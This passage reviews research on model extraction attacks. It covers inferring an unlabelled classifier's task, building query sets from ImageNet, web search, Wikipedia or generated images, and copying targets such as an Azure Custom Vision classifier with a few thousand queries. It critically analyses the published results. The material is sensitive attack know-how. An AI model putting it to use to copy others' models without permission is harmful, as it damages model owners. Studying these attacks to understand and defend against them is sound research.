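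Most extraction experiments give the attacker knowledge of the target's task without saying so. In 17 of the 47 papers on image classifiers that Oliynyk and colleagues reviewed, the attacker has data from the target's own distribution, which would be hard to obtain without knowing the task. Few of the 47 papers state their assumptions, so the reviewers had to infer most of these assumptions from the experiments. Orekondy and colleagues, unusually, did not tell their attacker what the classes meant, and the attacker relied on general photographs.

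Some models have only numbered outputs and no description. An investigator might find one on a seized device, or the owner of a private service might remove the output names on purpose. Undocumented models are also common in public repositories. *Can this Model Also Recognize Dogs?* (Kahana, Nathan and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1.2 million models on Hugging Face, the largest repository, and found that over 30% had no description page and another 28.9% had an empty page or an unfilled template. Anyone can download these models, so nobody needs to copy them through queries, but researchers can use them as real cases to test methods of inferring what a model is for.

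### Searching ImageNet for a match

In *Finding Meaningful Distributions of ML Black-boxes under Forensic Investigation*, Zhang, Fang and colleagues (2023) consider an investigator who can send images to a model and receives only hard labels such as "class 3". They look for real images similar enough to the training set to be useful in later work, including copying, rather than trying to recover the training set itself. The candidates come from ImageNet, whose 1,000 categories are the leaves of a tree of concepts in which airliners are close to warplanes and far from sharks.

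The search treats each of the target's classes separately. For class $i$ and a selection of images $\omega$, it tries to maximise

$$\alpha\, L_i(\omega) + (1-\alpha)\, S(\omega)$$

where $\alpha$ sets the balance between two scores. The functional score $L_i$ is the share of the images that the target assigns to class $i$, counting copies that the investigator has shifted, rotated, tilted or covered with slight noise. These distortions help because a classifier should be stable on images of its own task, while its answers to other images may change easily. The semantic score $S$ is the average closeness of the selected images in the tree, where closeness is one divided by the number of steps between two categories.

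For the aeroplane class of a CIFAR-10 classifier, airliners (0.94), wings (0.92), warplanes (0.84), hammerhead sharks (0.74) and alps (0.60) had the highest functional scores. The method keeps the categories above a threshold, groups those close together in the tree and selects the group with the highest functional score. This removes the hammerhead sharks. The method then discards any image in the group that the target assigned to another class.

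Zhang and colleagues first tested the functional score alone on a classifier they had trained on ten ImageNet categories, using 50 fresh images from each category in the collection. The best match was the right category for six of the ten classes and a similar-looking animal for the other four, such as a dugong for a grey whale. In those four cases the true category was not among the top two matches, although ImageNet contains it. For the CIFAR-10 classifier, nine of the ten best matches were sensible. The tenth matched the truck class to "entertainment center", which they attributed to the rectangular shape.

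They then copied the CIFAR-10 classifier, which was 94.9% accurate, with 5,000 images from each of several sources.

| Source of the 5,000 images | Accuracy of the copy |
|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 images withheld from the target | 81.3% |
| ImageNet search, both scores | 72.0% |
| ImageNet search, functional score only | 63.0% |
| Caltech101, a collection of 101 kinds of object | 45.5% |
| ImageNet, random | 35.5% |
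| Oxford Flowers | 34.4% |

With the same number of training answers, the search produced a copy twice as accurate as random ImageNet images did. Caltech101, which a person might have picked by eye as similar to CIFAR-10, did much worse than the search because the copy trained on it recognised almost no cars (0.1%) or horses (0.3%), though it recognised 83.8% of ships.

The figure for random images is far below the 88.2% that Atli and colleagues obtained from 100,000 general photographs. They had twenty times as many queries, full probabilities and a pretrained copy, while Zhang and colleagues mention no pretraining. Pretraining makes off-task answers more useful, so the search might well give a smaller advantage when the copy is pretrained.

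### Generating the test images

ImageNet contains no X-rays and relatively few kinds of scene, so a search of it cannot identify every task. Zhang, Fang and Chang (2024), in *Domain Bridge*, replaced the fixed collection with Stable Diffusion, a program that generates images from text. The investigator starts with a description as broad as "place", generates images from it and sends them to the target. Other programs caption the images that landed in the class of interest and condense the captions, and the new descriptions produce the next batch. Each description, represented as a list of numbers $e$, receives the score

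$$V(e) = \Pr[\,M(G(e)) = i\,] - \lambda\,\mathbb{E}[\cos(E(G(e)),\, e)]$$

where $G(e)$ is an image generated from the description, $M$ is the target, and $E$ converts the image back into the same kind of list. The first term is the probability that the image lands in class $i$. The second term penalises narrow descriptions, because images of "a silver car in a parking lot" stay closer to their description than images of "a car" do.

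People judged that this method correctly identified 360 of the 365 classes in a scene classifier, while the ImageNet search identified 159. On two models from Hugging Face, the method recognised the brands in a three-class shoe classifier and 97 of the 100 dishes in a food classifier. The three dishes it missed were soups, whose captions listed the ingredients instead of the name.

It worked less well for classes that differ only in a detail. For a classifier of facial attributes, it always identified the subject as faces, but it described "big nose" as "man, sims 4", a reference to a video game. For "no beard" it produced "man, tie and shirt", which may accurately describe what the classifier had learned.

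Copying the CIFAR-10 classifier with 5,000 generated images gave 84.8% accuracy, slightly more than copying it with the withheld CIFAR-10 images. *Domain Bridge* compares this with 35.5% for the ImageNet search. However, that figure and the accuracies for all ten classes are identical to the 2023 paper's results for random ImageNet images. The search reached 72.0% in that paper, so generating images improved accuracy by about 13 points rather than 49.

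### Two domain inference attacks

Gu and Chen considered an attacker who wants to reconstruct a model's training data, a technique called model inversion. Like copying, model inversion works better when the attacker starts with similar data. The attack in *GAN-based Domain Inference Attack* needs only the format of the target's inputs and outputs and a set of candidate datasets. For each candidate, the attacker trains a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which one network produces artificial images and another learns to tell them from real ones. The target's predictions influence this training and distort it less when the candidate resembles the target's own data, so the attacker ranks the candidates by the amount of distortion. Gu and Chen scored the rankings with a measure used for search engines, which rewards placing the most relevant items near the top. The results were weaker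 on the CIFAR datasets.

A ranking of whole datasets is of little use when the target resembles only a few classes in each. Gu and Chen (2023), in *Adaptive Domain Inference Attack*, report that the GAN method does poorly in that case, and their new attack searches by class instead. The attacker knows the image size and the number of classes, and receives a probability for every class. The attacker arranges a pool of images in a tree of datasets and classes, draws 1,000 images at random and measures how evenly the target spreads its probabilities $v_1, \dots, v_m$ over its $m$ classes:

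$$\frac{1}{\ln m}\sum_{j} v_j \ln\frac{1}{v_j}$$

This normalised entropy is 1 when all classes are equally likely and 0 when the target assigns all probability to one class. The attack treats an image as recognised if it scores 0.83 or less. It then draws more often from that image's class and, to a lesser extent, its dataset, and less often from the sources of unrecognised images. It stops when the average entropy over a batch falls to 0.83, usually after 40 to 50 rounds.

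Gu and Chen tested the attack on five classifiers, each trained on ten classes drawn from seven datasets of digits, letters, faces, clothes and everyday objects. The images the attack selected were closer to the real training data than the GAN method's images were, and their benefit to model inversion was about 20% greater.

The experiments favoured the attack because they removed the target's classes from the attacker's pool but left similar classes in. A target trained on three handwritten digits, for example, could still lead the attack to the other seven. If the pool contains nothing like the target's classes, the attack doesn't settle, and the researchers suggest giving up after about 100 rounds. The attack also did much worse when the owner had trained the target on scrambled images, although scrambling reduced the target's accuracy by up to 7%. Gu, He and Chen (2025), in *Adaptive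 Domain Inference Attack with Concept Hierarchy*, later added a simpler attack based on hypothesis testing, and report that the adaptive attack still needs the fewest queries.

### Why a confident answer is weak evidence

All of these methods assume that a target model responds differently to the kind of image it was built to classify. It often does, but a classifier has to divide its probability among the classes it knows, and it usually has no class for "none of these". *Finding Input Data Domains of Image Classification Models with Hard-Label Black-Box Access*, a 2024 talk by Zhang, Fang and Chang, uses the example of a model that detects glasses on human faces and may give the same answer for a cat.

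The final-layer equation from the traffic-sign example can also give high confidence on images unlike any in the training data. Suppose an odd image activates the same features twice as strongly as a normal one. If the constants are zero, a log ratio of 2 between two classes becomes 4, and the favoured class's share of their combined probability rises from 88% to 98%. The odd image is further than the normal one from the boundary between the classes, but not necessarily closer to the training images of either class.

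The entropy threshold of 0.83 is also lenient. With ten classes, an answer passes if the top class has a probability of about 0.44 and the other nine share the rest equally. An even split between two classes has an entropy of only 0.30, so it passes easily. Gu and Chen chose the threshold because it gave the best results in their experiments, so it may not suit a target that is confident about everything, such as the eye-disease classifier on which adaptive selection failed in *Knockoff Nets*. A 2023 study of Microsoft's Azure Custom Vision also relied on the target's confidence to screen images from the web.

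Hard labels do not reveal confidence, so the ImageNet search uses consistency instead, which can be just as misleading. Hammerhead sharks scored 0.74 as aeroplanes, the same as bullfrogs scored as frogs. The entertainment centres scored 0.96 as trucks, tied for the highest of any match for the CIFAR-10 classifier. A threshold strict enough to exclude them would have excluded nearly every correct match too. A wider search also produces more chance matches. If one irrelevant category in a hundred scored above 0.9 for some class, a search of 1,000 categories would turn up about ten of them.

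An owner can create false matches deliberately. Zhang and colleagues trained a classifier on 60,000 handwritten digits and added 500 CIFAR-10 images to each class, pairing zeros with aeroplanes, for example. The classifier still recognised digits with 99.2% accuracy, but the search labelled the class for zero as wings, airliners, warplanes and airships, with a score of 0.745. ImageNet has no category of handwritten digits, so the search could not have found the real task even without the decoys, but it might have reported no match.

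### Input type, subject, classes and training data

"What is this model for?" can mean several things, which need different evidence. The type of input, such as a colour image of a certain size, follows from what the service accepts, and the methods above assume it is known. It gives almost no information about the subject, since a bird classifier and a tumour classifier may accept identical files.

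An investigator has to compare candidate subject areas, because a single high score may be an accident. Zhang and colleagues did this with an undocumented three-class model from Hugging Face. Their search matched all three classes to ImageNet's "plant" branch, with scores from 0.72 to 0.81, but that branch contained only two kinds of flower. They therefore tried a collection of flowers, which averaged 0.36, and a collection of leaves, which averaged 0.83. The best-scoring leaf came from a plant in the bean family. The model's name, which they had withheld from the method, contained the word "beans". The method identified the subject correctly but did not establish what distinguished the three classes.

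Inferring what a model's classes mean requires images that differ in the feature that separates the classes. *Domain Bridge* could not provide such images for a Hugging Face model that detects pneumonia, and it described both classes as black-and-white chest X-rays showing ribs.

Kahana and colleagues also identify classes by sending the same 4,000 everyday photographs to every model and comparing the scores each output gives them. "Dog" outputs in different models have similar patterns of scores, even when few of the photographs show dogs. When they matched outputs from real Hugging Face models against more than 85,000 outputs with known meanings, the closest match was correct 40.6% of the time, far above chance. The method needs scores, not just hard labels.

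The training distribution is even harder to establish, because many datasets would produce nearly the same classifier. The best evidence is how a model behaves on individual training images. Another undocumented model on Hugging Face had 1,000 outputs, and the search matched 991 of them to single ImageNet categories, in ImageNet's order, which showed that the model used ImageNet's classes. Zhang and colleagues then tested it on ImageNet. It correctly classified 99.5% of the training images but only 69.5% of the test images, a gap that is hard to explain unless the model was trained on those training images.

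An attacker may need to know only a model's subject area to extract it. Someone who knows only that a model analyzes chest X-rays can collect chest X-rays and use the model's outputs as labels. Knowing what the classes mean would help the attacker balance them, and knowing the exact training distribution would help the attacker collect images that match it more closely, but the attack can proceed without either.

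### Whether inference saves queries

Inference uses queries too. If it takes $I$ queries, it saves the attacker something only when

$$I + N_{\text{on}} < N_{\text{off}}$$

where $N_{\text{on}}$ and $N_{\text{off}}$ are the numbers of on-task and off-task queries that produce equally good copies.

| Method | Queries spent on inference | Use of the result |
|---|---|---|
| GAN-based ranking | 12–24 million (estimate) | model inversion |
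| Adaptive search | 40,000–50,000 | model inversion |
| ImageNet search | at least 50,000 (estimate) | copying, with 5,000 images |
| Generated images | not reported | copying, with 5,000 images |
| Fixed photographs | 4,000 | finding models in a repository |

The first estimate comes from Gu and Chen's account of the GAN method, which sends about 240,000 images to the target in each of 50 to 100 passes. Their chart of measured queries goes up only to 8 million, but even that is well over 100 times as many as the adaptive search uses. The estimate for the ImageNet search covers 50 images from each of 1,000 categories but not the distorted copies, which would add to it. The 2024 talk by Zhang and colleagues gives computing times instead of queries. The ImageNet search took about 39 seconds on one high-end graphics processor, while generated images took 150 minutes, or 50 minutes if the ImageNet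 search supplied the starting point.

The *Knockoff Nets* results give some idea of whether a 50,000-query search would be worthwhile. Using the target's own training images instead of 60,000 general photographs saved at least 54,000 queries for birds, 45,700 for scenes, 36,700 for objects and 25,900 for eye disease. The true savings could be larger, because the experiment did not establish how many general photographs it would take to match the copies made with the training images. Birds are the only case in which the search would certainly have saved more queries than it used, and only if it had found data as good as the training set.

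The attacker can also train the copy on the answers to the search queries, and 50,000 answers to ImageNet photographs make up most of a *Knockoff Nets* transfer set. The comparison between 72.0% and 35.5% therefore unfairly favors the ImageNet search. The random copy had 5,000 answers, while the other attacker had received at least ten times as many before training began. A fair test would give both attackers the same total number of queries and let them use every answer. Neither of the copying experiments by Zhang's group does this, and Gu and Chen's attacks go no further than model inversion.

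In *Domain Bridge*, Zhang and colleagues also trained a copy without querying the target for labels. After inferring the ten class descriptions, they generated 50,000 images and trained a new model on them, using the descriptions as labels. It reached 95.2% accuracy, against 94.9% for the target. They queried the target only to infer the descriptions, so knowing what the classes mean helps this kind of attacker much more than one who relies on the target for labels. But the approach depends on a generator that can already produce good images of the subject, as Stable Diffusion can for cars and frogs. It would have failed on the pneumonia classifier, where the search never revealed which class was which.

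## Images from web search: the 2023 study of Azure Custom Vision

An attacker who knows a model's task can look for matching images with an ordinary search engine. Liu, Luo and colleagues tried this in *ShrewdAttack* (2023). They argue that off-task queries waste money, and that a copy would be useless to someone who did not know what it was for. They suggest getting matching data from web search, public datasets or the records of a real business.

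The targets ran on Azure Custom Vision, a Microsoft service that trains a classifier on a customer's images and returns a score for each class. Liu and colleagues trained both targets, using 5,000 images each. One sorted photographs of scenes into types such as buildings and glaciers, and the other sorted small grayscale images from Fashion-MNIST, a standard test dataset, into kinds of clothing.

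The researchers gathered queries by searching Google Images for task-related keywords and downloading the results in bulk. They also added images from the two collections that had supplied the targets' training data. A search engine would not normally provide such in-distribution images.

### Five steps between the search and the copy

The copy started from SqueezeNet, a small network pretrained on ImageNet. Before sending any queries, Liu and colleagues thinned out the pool of images so that few near-duplicates remained. They compressed each image to a short list of numbers, grouped similar images into clusters and divided each cluster into bands by distance from its centre. They then drew images at random from every band, in proportion to its size.

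The attacker queried the target in five rounds. In each round, the copy classified a batch of images, and the attacker sent the target only those for which the copy's highest probability was below 0.9. The attacker then kept only the answers that the target gave with high confidence. Discarding the others improved the copy but saved no queries, because the attacker had already sent those images to the target.

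The images that were never sent still contributed to training. For each one, the attacker kept a running average $Z$ of the copy's own predictions $z$:

$$Z \leftarrow \alpha Z + (1-\alpha)z, \qquad \tilde z = \frac{Z}{1-\alpha^t}$$

Here $\alpha$ sets how slowly the average changes and $t$ counts the updates. The division corrects for $Z$ starting at zero. Training penalised the squared difference between the copy's current prediction and $\tilde z$, which encouraged stable predictions on unlabelled images. A small number of unlabelled images helped, but too many interfered with learning from the target's answers.

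| | Scenes | Clothing |
|---|---|---|
| Target accuracy | 94.7% | 91% |
| Images from web search | 9,149 | 30,626 |
| Images from the benchmark collection | 7,301 | 10,000 |
| Whole pool | 16,450 | 40,626 |
| Left after clustering | 3,786 | 10,759 |
| Sent to the target | 1,204 | 2,150 |
| Copy accuracy, whole pool (relative accuracy) | 91% (96.10%) | 86.67% (95.24%) |
| Copy accuracy, web images only (relative accuracy) | 88.33% (93.27%) | 84% (92.31%) |

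The query totals are for the mixed pools. Liu and colleagues do not give separate totals for the copies made from web images alone, so it is unknown how many queries an attacker with only a search engine would need.

### How much of the saving came from the data

Clustering cut the number of images by a factor of 4.3 for scenes and 3.8 for clothing. Skipping images that the copy already classified confidently cut it by a further factor of 3.1 for scenes and 5.0 for clothing. Together these steps account for the whole reduction, from 16,450 images to 1,204 for scenes and from 40,626 to 2,150 for clothing. The pools already consisted of on-task images, so choosing on-task data did not contribute to the reduction.

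An attacker could apply the same steps to general photographs. *Army of Thieves* (2024) describes a similar pipeline that uses five copies instead of one. The attacker uses the copies' confident predictions as training labels, without querying the original model, and chooses queries from the remaining images.

The starting figures of 16,450 and 40,626 are also a generous baseline, because Liu and colleagues do not show that an attacker would have needed answers to the whole pool. They do not report how accurate a copy trained on all those answers would have been. When they chose 3,786 scenes at random instead of by clustering, accuracy fell only from 91% to 88.33%. For clothing, random selection lowered it from 86.67% to 82%.

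The best evidence on data choice comes from a small preliminary test, in which the researchers sent each target classifier a sample of the web images. The scene classifier was confident about 408 of 519 images (78.61%), and the clothing classifier about 501 of 1,658 (30.22%). The attacker therefore needed about 1.3 queries per confident answer for scenes and 3.3 for clothing, 2.6 times as many, even though both samples came from searches for the right subject. This is probably because web photographs of clothes look less like Fashion-MNIST's tiny grey pictures than web photographs of glaciers look like the scene collection.

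These rates measure how many answers the attacker could keep, which may differ from how many were useful, since confidence is weak evidence of relevance. Still, keeping only confident answers raised the accuracy of all four copies by 4 to 5.3 points.

### Weak points of the Azure comparison

*ShrewdAttack* contains no experiment with off-task images. It supports its claim that such images waste queries with reasoning and with the large query counts that earlier papers reported for attacks on other targets. Running the same pipeline on general photographs and comparing the copies would have tested the claim directly.

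The comparison between the mixed pools and the web images alone comes closest to testing relevance. The mixed pools produced copies that were 2.67 points more accurate on both tasks, which Liu and colleagues attribute to closer relevance. But the mixed pool was also 80% larger for scenes and a third larger for clothing, so the improvement might have come simply from having more images.

The difference may not be reliable either. Every accuracy reported for a copy is a multiple of 1/300, which suggests a test of 300 images. If so, the 2.67-point difference amounts to eight images, about what chance alone could produce. It is also unclear where the clothing test images came from, since the attacker's pool included all 10,000 pictures in Fashion-MNIST's test set.

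According to the abstract, the attack queried only 7.32% and 5.30% of the training data. These are percentages of the attacker's own image pool, so adding redundant images to the pool would lower them without saving any queries. Each target was trained on 5,000 images, so on the measure proposed by Oliynyk and colleagues, the attack used 0.24 queries per training example for scenes and 0.43 for clothing. Both figures are low but within the usual range for experiments on image classifiers.

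The totals appear to leave out the queries from the preliminary test. Adding them would give 1,723 queries for scenes and 3,808 for clothing, or 34% and 76% of the size of the targets' training sets. These figures may overstate the number of queries needed, because the sampled images came from the search results and the attacker could have reused the answers. The attacker also needed the test only to decide how many web images to mix with the benchmark images.

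Even with these corrections, a few thousand queries to a commercial platform produced copies with over 95% relative accuracy, and the one detector the researchers tried did not flag the queries. The study shows that the full method works, but not how much of its success depends on the search results matching the task.

### A comparison with general photographs

*StolenLoRA* (Wang, Teng and colleagues, 2025) later included the missing comparison, but with generated images instead of images from a search engine. It assumed that the attacker knew the target's class names. A language model turned each name into varied descriptions of a subject, background, angle, lighting and style, and an image generator produced a picture from each description. The targets were large pretrained image models adapted to a task with LoRA.

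Each attacker made 10,000 queries. The table compares general web photographs, web photographs whose captions resembled the class names, and generated images. The results for generated images come from the simple version of the attack, which sent the images without selecting among them. Some copies started from the same pretrained weights as the target, and others started from different weights.

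| Task | Target | Same weights: general photographs | Same weights: generated | Different weights: general photographs | Different weights: matched by caption | Different weights: generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 88.1% | 71.0% | 75.4% | 6.8% | 17.6% | 45.7% |
| Objects | 94.5% | 85.7% | 87.6% | 41.3% | 48.2% | 51.8% |
| Indoor scenes | 85.5% | 79.2% | 82.4% | 41.8% | 55.9% | 59.2% |
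| Food | 91.1% | 82.5% | 79.0% | 14.5% | 40.6% | 43.2% |
| Flowers | 98.7% | 76.2% | 93.7% | 14.2% | 48.3% | 59.3% |

When the copy shared the target's weights, on-task images usually gave it a small advantage, though the gain for flowers was 17.5 points and general photographs did better for food. When the weights differed, generated images did best on every task, raising accuracy for birds from 6.8% to 45.7%. This fits the traffic-sign results, where general photographs worked well only if the target and the copy had similar pretraining.

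The different weights may also have been a weaker starting point, because they were trained on a smaller dataset and without labels. This could explain some of the low scores, but it would not explain why generated images helped so much.

The photographs matched by caption are the closest equivalent to a keyword search. They fell between the other two sources on all five tasks when the weights differed, and for food they gave most of the benefit of generated images. The method comes from *Efficient and Effective Model Extraction* (Zhu, Hu and colleagues, 2024), which originally compared the target's class names with ImageNet's and drew more photographs from categories with similar names. Its CIFAR-10 copy reached 94.4% accuracy with 100,000 queries, against 95.0% for the target. An attack that chose its queries step by step reached 90.7% with the same number. Zhu and colleagues also changed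 how they trained the copy, so the difference cannot all be attributed to class names.

Wang and colleagues also tested a selective version that sent the target only those images on which the copy was uncertain or disagreed with the description. With different weights, selection added 4.4 points for birds, while changing the images added almost 39. For objects, selection added 13.3 points and changing the images added 10.4. With shared weights, selection had mixed effects and lowered the result for flowers by 6.3 points.

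All these comparisons hold the number of queries fixed, so they show how much better the copy became but not how many general photographs would have produced an equally good copy. That number could be very large for tasks on which general photographs reached only 7% or 14%.

### When the class name is not enough

A class name may leave out the feature that makes an image useful. In a satellite-image classifier, "forest" means a forest viewed from above, but an image generator given only that word will usually draw trees seen from the ground. Zhuang, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied this problem in *Stealix*, using target models that returned only hard labels.

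The attacker did not use class names but had one real image for each class. A program looked for a description in words that matched the image, generated ten pictures from it and sent them to the target. It scored each description by the share of its pictures that the target assigned to the intended class. The program then combined and altered the images behind the better descriptions, and used misclassified pictures as examples of what to avoid. In one case, the starting image for "person" also contained a large dog. The first description produced pictures of dogs, none of which the target classified as a person, and a later description removed the dogs.

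Every picture sent during this search counted toward the budget of 500 queries per class, and the copy trained on all the answers. Neither the ImageNet search nor *Domain Bridge* accounted for its search queries in this way.

| Task | Target | Off-task images | Generated from class names | Generated from refined descriptions | Target's own training images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | 98.2% | 40.1% | 51.2% | 65.9% | 95.6% |
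| Main object in a photograph | 82.7% | 22.3% | 24.0% | 40.0% | 34.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 93.8% | 24.4% | 27.4% | 49.6% | 76.7% |
| Objects in mixed styles, such as sketches and paintings | 83.9% | 39.3% | 31.9% | 48.4% | 74.6% |

Images generated from class names were only slightly better than off-task images for two of the tasks, and worse for the task with mixed styles. For that task, the off-task images were real CIFAR-10 photographs, and the class names used to generate images didn't specify sketches or clip art. For the CIFAR-10 task, the off-task images were satellite pictures, which are a poor substitute for a broad collection such as ImageNet, so the comparison probably understates how well off-task data can work.

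The target's own training images were far more useful than generated ones, except in the second row. That target had only about 73 training images per class, so the attacker using generated images could send many more queries. The satellite result shows most clearly how much the generated images could still improve, with 65.9% for the refined descriptions and 95.6% for real training images.

To approximate writing a better description by hand, Zhuang and colleagues told a vision-language model the class name and had it describe each starting image. Its descriptions included phrases such as "aerial view", but the copy reached only 55.2%. The target assigned 41.0% of the resulting pictures to the intended class, compared with 73.7% for the refined descriptions.

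Refining the descriptions took longer. On one graphics processor, the satellite attack took 6.3 hours with refined descriptions, 3.3 hours with class names and half an hour with off-task images. An attacker with a fast computer might accept the extra time if the target charges a lot per query, but might prefer to send more images if queries are cheap.

### Copies from very few answers

In *Towards Few-Call Model Stealing via Active Self-Paced Knowledge Distillation*, Hondru and Ionescu (2023) also generated images from class names, but focused on attackers who could make very few queries. They produced 5,000 images for each CIFAR-10 class, using plain prompts such as "a photo of a dog". The attacker sent a small selection to the target, favouring typical images over outliers, then gave each remaining image a provisional label based on the five most similar images that the target had labelled.

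The 2023 study measured agreement with the target, not accuracy. The table below shows results for a small network called Half-AlexNet. Both copies used the same generated images, so the difference between them comes from selection and provisional labels, not from the choice of data.

| Answers from the target | Ordinary training | With selection and provisional labels |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 19.4% | 25.9% |
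| 40 | 27.7% | 40.9% |
| 160 | 36.3% | 46.0% |
| 640 | 43.6% | 48.3% |
| 5,120 | 52.5% | 53.5% |
| 40,960 | 66.3% | 67.8% |

With 40 answers, the extra steps raised agreement by 13 points. Ordinary training needed more than 320 answers to reach the same level, so the steps saved at least seven-eighths of the queries. The benefit had almost disappeared by 5,120 answers. Few-query methods can therefore save a large share of a small number of queries and still produce a poor copy. A copy with 40.9% agreement would be of little use to someone who wanted a replacement for the target.

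Real off-task images sometimes did better than generated on-task ones. With images from Stable Diffusion, Hondru and Ionescu's method did worse than *Knockoff Nets* with budgets between 320 and 10,240 queries. The *Knockoff Nets* attacker used CIFAR-100, which has different classes from CIFAR-10 but the same kind of tiny photograph. Hondru and Ionescu's method stayed ahead when they used another generator, GLIDE. By a standard measure of the distance between image collections, GLIDE's images were closer to the real CIFAR-10 images (35.8 against 47.5 for Stable Diffusion, where lower is closer). The attacker's images evidently had to match CIFAR-10 in more than subject.

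### Whether the target's answers are still needed

An image generated from the word "dog" already has a label, so the attacker could train a model without querying the target. Hondru and Ionescu tested this with a larger network and concluded that queries are necessary. Training on 40,960 generated images with the class names as labels gave 52.7% agreement, compared with 75.4% when the target labelled them. With only 640 answers from the target and provisional labels for the other images, agreement was 54.1%.

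The gap of almost 23 points is puzzling, though. The provisional labels differed from the class names in the prompts for only about 2% of images, so mislabelled pictures can hardly explain it. The probabilities the target gave to classes other than its top choice may have helped, or the model without queries may have been poorly trained. With up to 16 images per class, that model scored about 8%, below the 10% expected from guessing.

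*Domain Bridge*, by contrast, trained a model without the target's labels that was just as accurate as the target. The attacker still needed queries to learn what the classes were, but a public service that lists its classes would reveal much of this. An attacker with a good generator may have little reason to copy a classifier for common subjects such as cats and cars. The target's answers are more useful when its classes follow rules that their names do not reveal, or when the attacker wants a copy that makes the same mistakes.

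### What changed by 2025 and 2026

By 2025, attackers could use language models to write thousands of varied descriptions for an image generator instead of relying on search engine results. In *StolenLoRA*, removing the language model lowered accuracy by 4.7 to 12.1 points across two tasks and both kinds of starting weights. Replacing GPT-4o mini with the stronger GPT-4o raised accuracy by 0.8 to 4.4 points.

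Better pretrained models also helped the attacker. *Examining the Threat Landscape* (2025) reports that copies built on foundation models (large models pretrained on massive datasets) are much stronger, even when the target was not built on one. Copy and target agreed more often when both were built on foundation models. The Azure copies started from SqueezeNet, which was small even by 2023 standards.

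The published figures for generated images are probably lower than an attacker would get in 2026. GLIDE dates from 2021, Stable Diffusion 2 from 2022 and the generator in *StolenLoRA* from 2023. Newer generators should follow descriptions more closely and produce fewer unusable pictures, but they will help less with subjects that are rare in their training data. Zhuang and colleagues found medical images difficult for this reason, and an attacker copying a medical classifier may still need real scans.

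## Filtering a public text collection by a description of the task

Someone copying a text classifier can take queries from Wikipedia, which has sentences on almost any subject. Few of them suit a particular target, so the attacker has to filter them. *MeaeQ* (Dai, Lv and colleagues, 2023) does this using a one-sentence description of the target's task. The paper focuses on attackers who can send only a few hundred queries and receive only hard labels.

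### Too few answers in the rare class

When Dai and colleagues sent random Wikipedia sentences to a hate speech classifier, one answer was up to 30 times as common as the other. At that ratio, collecting 100 examples of the rarer answer takes about 3,100 queries on average. If the two answers were equally common, it would take about 200.

Artificial inputs can be even worse. Pal, Gupta and colleagues report in *Supplementary material for ACTIVETHIEF* (2020) that a CIFAR-10 classifier labelled 98.4% of random-pixel images as frogs.

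### A description, a threshold and clusters

The filter in MeaeQ is a language inference model, which takes two sentences and estimates the probability that the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. Dai and colleagues used an existing model, BART-large, and paired every sentence $x$ in a large Wikipedia extract with a description $h$, such as "This is a movie review." They kept the sentence if

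$$p_{\text{entail}}(x,h) \ge 0.95$$

Many of the remaining sentences say much the same thing, so the next step picks a varied subset. If the budget is $k$ queries, the stated aim is to find the $k$ sentences with the largest total distance between them,

$$\sum_{i,j}\bigl(1-\cos(v_i,v_j)\bigr)$$

where $v_i$ is the list of numbers with which the inference model represents sentence $i$. Nobody knows a fast way to solve this exactly for a large pool. Dai and colleagues instead grouped the sentences into $k$ clusters and took the one nearest the centre of each, much as the Azure attackers thinned out their web images.

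They describe this as an approximation, but it favours a different kind of sentence. Maximising total distance would select unusual sentences at the edges of the pool, whereas this method selects sentences near the centre of each cluster, which are typical of their neighbours. The substitution probably helped, judging by the graph-network results below.

### Agreement with a few hundred queries

Dai and colleagues trained four targets themselves. One detected hate speech in forum posts, one sorted news by topic, and two classified film reviews as positive or negative, one using single sentences and the other whole reviews. Targets and copies both started from BERT, a pretrained language model. The table gives average agreement over ten runs at the smallest budget for each task. In the second random column, the attacker also chose sentences at random but sent them in several rounds.

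| Task | Queries | Random | Random, in rounds | Uncertainty | MeaeQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 191 | 45.2% | 44.3% | 53.2% | 75.8% |
| Film reviews, sentences | 201 | 67.8% | 73.9% | 74.1% | 82.5% |
| Film reviews, whole | 120 | 53.4% | 55.2% | 56.3% | 65.3% |
| News topics | 360 | 75.9% | 81.1% | 76.3% | 81.9% |

The hate speech copies trained on random sentences had evidently learned nothing. All ten had 45.2% agreement and 50.0% accuracy, the scores a model would get by giving every sentence the same answer. With a class ratio of 30 to 1, 191 queries yield only about six examples of the rarer class. The uncertainty rule also did poorly, averaging 53.2% agreement, less than the 54.8% a copy would reach by always giving the other answer.

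MeaeQ's advantage on hate speech shrank as the budget grew. With 574 queries, MeaeQ reached 81.0% and the uncertainty rule 78.7%. The uncertainty rule needed two to three times as many queries (between 382 and 574) to match what MeaeQ achieved with 191.

The gain on news topics was small because a random Wikipedia sentence is already fairly close to the task. Dai and colleagues point out that many Wikipedia articles can pass for news. Sending random sentences in rounds did almost as well as MeaeQ on this task, and five points better than sending them all at once. Both random methods select sentences the same way, so the five-point difference must come from how the copies were trained. That difference is equal to most of MeaeQ's gain over sending random sentences all at once.

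### Separating relevance from variety

Dai and colleagues tested the relevance filter and the clustering step by removing each in turn and copying the sentence-level film-review classifier again. Agreement was lower at every budget without the filter, but mainly at the smallest budgets without clustering. One would expect clustering to matter less at larger budgets, since a larger budget means more clusters, and once there are as many clusters as sentences, the attacker sends the whole filtered pool.

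A second experiment tests relevance more directly. Dai and colleagues copied the classifier of whole film reviews using texts chosen at random from three pools, so that only the source of the text changed. The table also includes MeaeQ's results for comparison.

| Source of the queries | 120 queries | 200 queries | 320 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia, random | 53.4% | 59.8% | 63.2% |
| Wikipedia, MeaeQ | 65.3% | 73.4% | 79.9% |
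| Film-review sentences from another dataset, random | 70.8% | 72.3% | 76.5% |
| The target's own training reviews, random | 75.5% | 80.0% | 84.7% |

Using 800 random Wikipedia sentences gave only 66.8%, less than 120 queries from the target's own reviews. The film-review sentences from the other dataset also beat the 800 Wikipedia sentences, but this comparison is less reliable because the Wikipedia result varied widely between runs (a standard deviation of 11 points). This is one of the few direct tests of on-task data from a source other than the target's own, the kind of data that Oliynyk and colleagues found least studied for images.

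MeaeQ closed about half the gap between random Wikipedia sentences and the target's own reviews at 120 queries, and more than three-quarters at 320. Some of that improvement is due to clustering, which the methods in the other three rows don't use.

### ActiveThief and selection by uncertainty

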